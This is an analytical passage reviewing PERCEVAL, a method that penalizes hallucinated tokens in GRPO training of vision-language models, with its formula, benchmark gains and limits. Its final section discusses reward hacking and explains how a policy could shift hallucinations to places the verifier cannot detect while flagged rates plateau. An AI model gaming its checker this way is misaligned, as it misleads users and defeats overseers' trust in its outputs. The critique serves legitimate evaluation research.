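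Models may also learn less from machine-made labels than from human ones. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) trained a video model to mark false passages in captions. The model scored 55.6% on a measure that favours precision when trained on 500 human-labelled examples, and 42.5% when trained on 500 synthetic ones. The task and the labelling differ from PERCEVAL's, so this result only suggests a possible problem for PERCEVAL. Min and colleagues do not compare PERCEVAL's flags with human labels in their main results.

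PERCEVAL may also share the policy's blind spots, since both start from Qwen2.5-VL models of the same size. Fine-tuning may have corrected some of those blind spots.

#### Lowering the advantage of flagged words

In ordinary GRPO, every token in a response receives the same advantage, *A*. PERCEVAL changes it for flagged tokens:

$$A_t=A-\alpha\,m_t\,|A|$$

Here *mₜ* is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Min and colleagues set α to 0.1. In a correct response with an advantage of +1, the advantage drops to +0.9 for a flagged phrase and stays at +1 for the rest. In a wrong response with an advantage of −1, it drops to −1.1 for a flagged phrase.

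The policy therefore learns which words were wrong, but training still raises the probability of a false phrase in a correct response, only slightly less than it raises that of the surrounding words. If every response in the group earns the same reward, *A* is 0 and the flags have no effect.

Raising α to 0.3 strengthened the penalty, but the smaller model then did worse than under ordinary GRPO on three of four benchmarks. Min and colleagues attribute this to penalizing the harmless words, such as articles and prepositions, inside each flagged phrase. Wrongly flagged phrases would have a similar effect, which a higher α would also magnify.

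On V*, a visual search test, PERCEVAL raised accuracy from 80.1% under GRPO to 83.2% for the three-billion-parameter policy and from 84.3% to 86.4% for the seven-billion-parameter one. V* has only 191 questions, so the gains are six and four more correct answers. Each policy also improved on six of the seven other benchmarks. The smaller one did slightly worse on BLINK, a test of basic visual skills, and the larger one did worse on ChartQA.

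Some of these gains were on mathematics, although Min and colleagues applied PERCEVAL only to perception questions during training. This is some evidence that better perception carries over to other kinds of image. However, they chose α by comparing scores on four of the eight benchmarks, which may have favoured their method. None of the eight is dedicated to hallucination.

PERCEVAL needs no captions, so it can also check answers about users' photos after training, which a scorer that depends on human captions could not do. When it flags an error, the policy's text is cut just before the false words and the policy continues from there. With up to four corrections, the smaller policy reached 88.0% on V*, compared with 85.3% for taking the most common of four answers.

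#### The reward-hacking test

Min and colleagues found that the share of responses PERCEVAL flagged fell at first during training and then levelled off. They argue that this plateau shows real improvement without significant reward hacking, because a continuing fall would have suggested that the policy was learning to deceive PERCEVAL.

The plateau is weak evidence, because the test counts only hallucinations that PERCEVAL detects. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses contain a hallucination it detects and another 10 contain only hallucinations it misses. If training lowers the 40 to 20 and raises the 10 to 30, the flagged share falls from 40% to 20% and can then stay there, while half the responses contain a hallucination throughout. A continuing fall would be just as ambiguous, because either real improvement or a shift to undetected hallucinations could produce it.

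Human labels from several points in training would show whether the policy hallucinated less or only moved its hallucinations to places where PERCEVAL cannot detect them. A test of Fact-RLHF would also need such labels.
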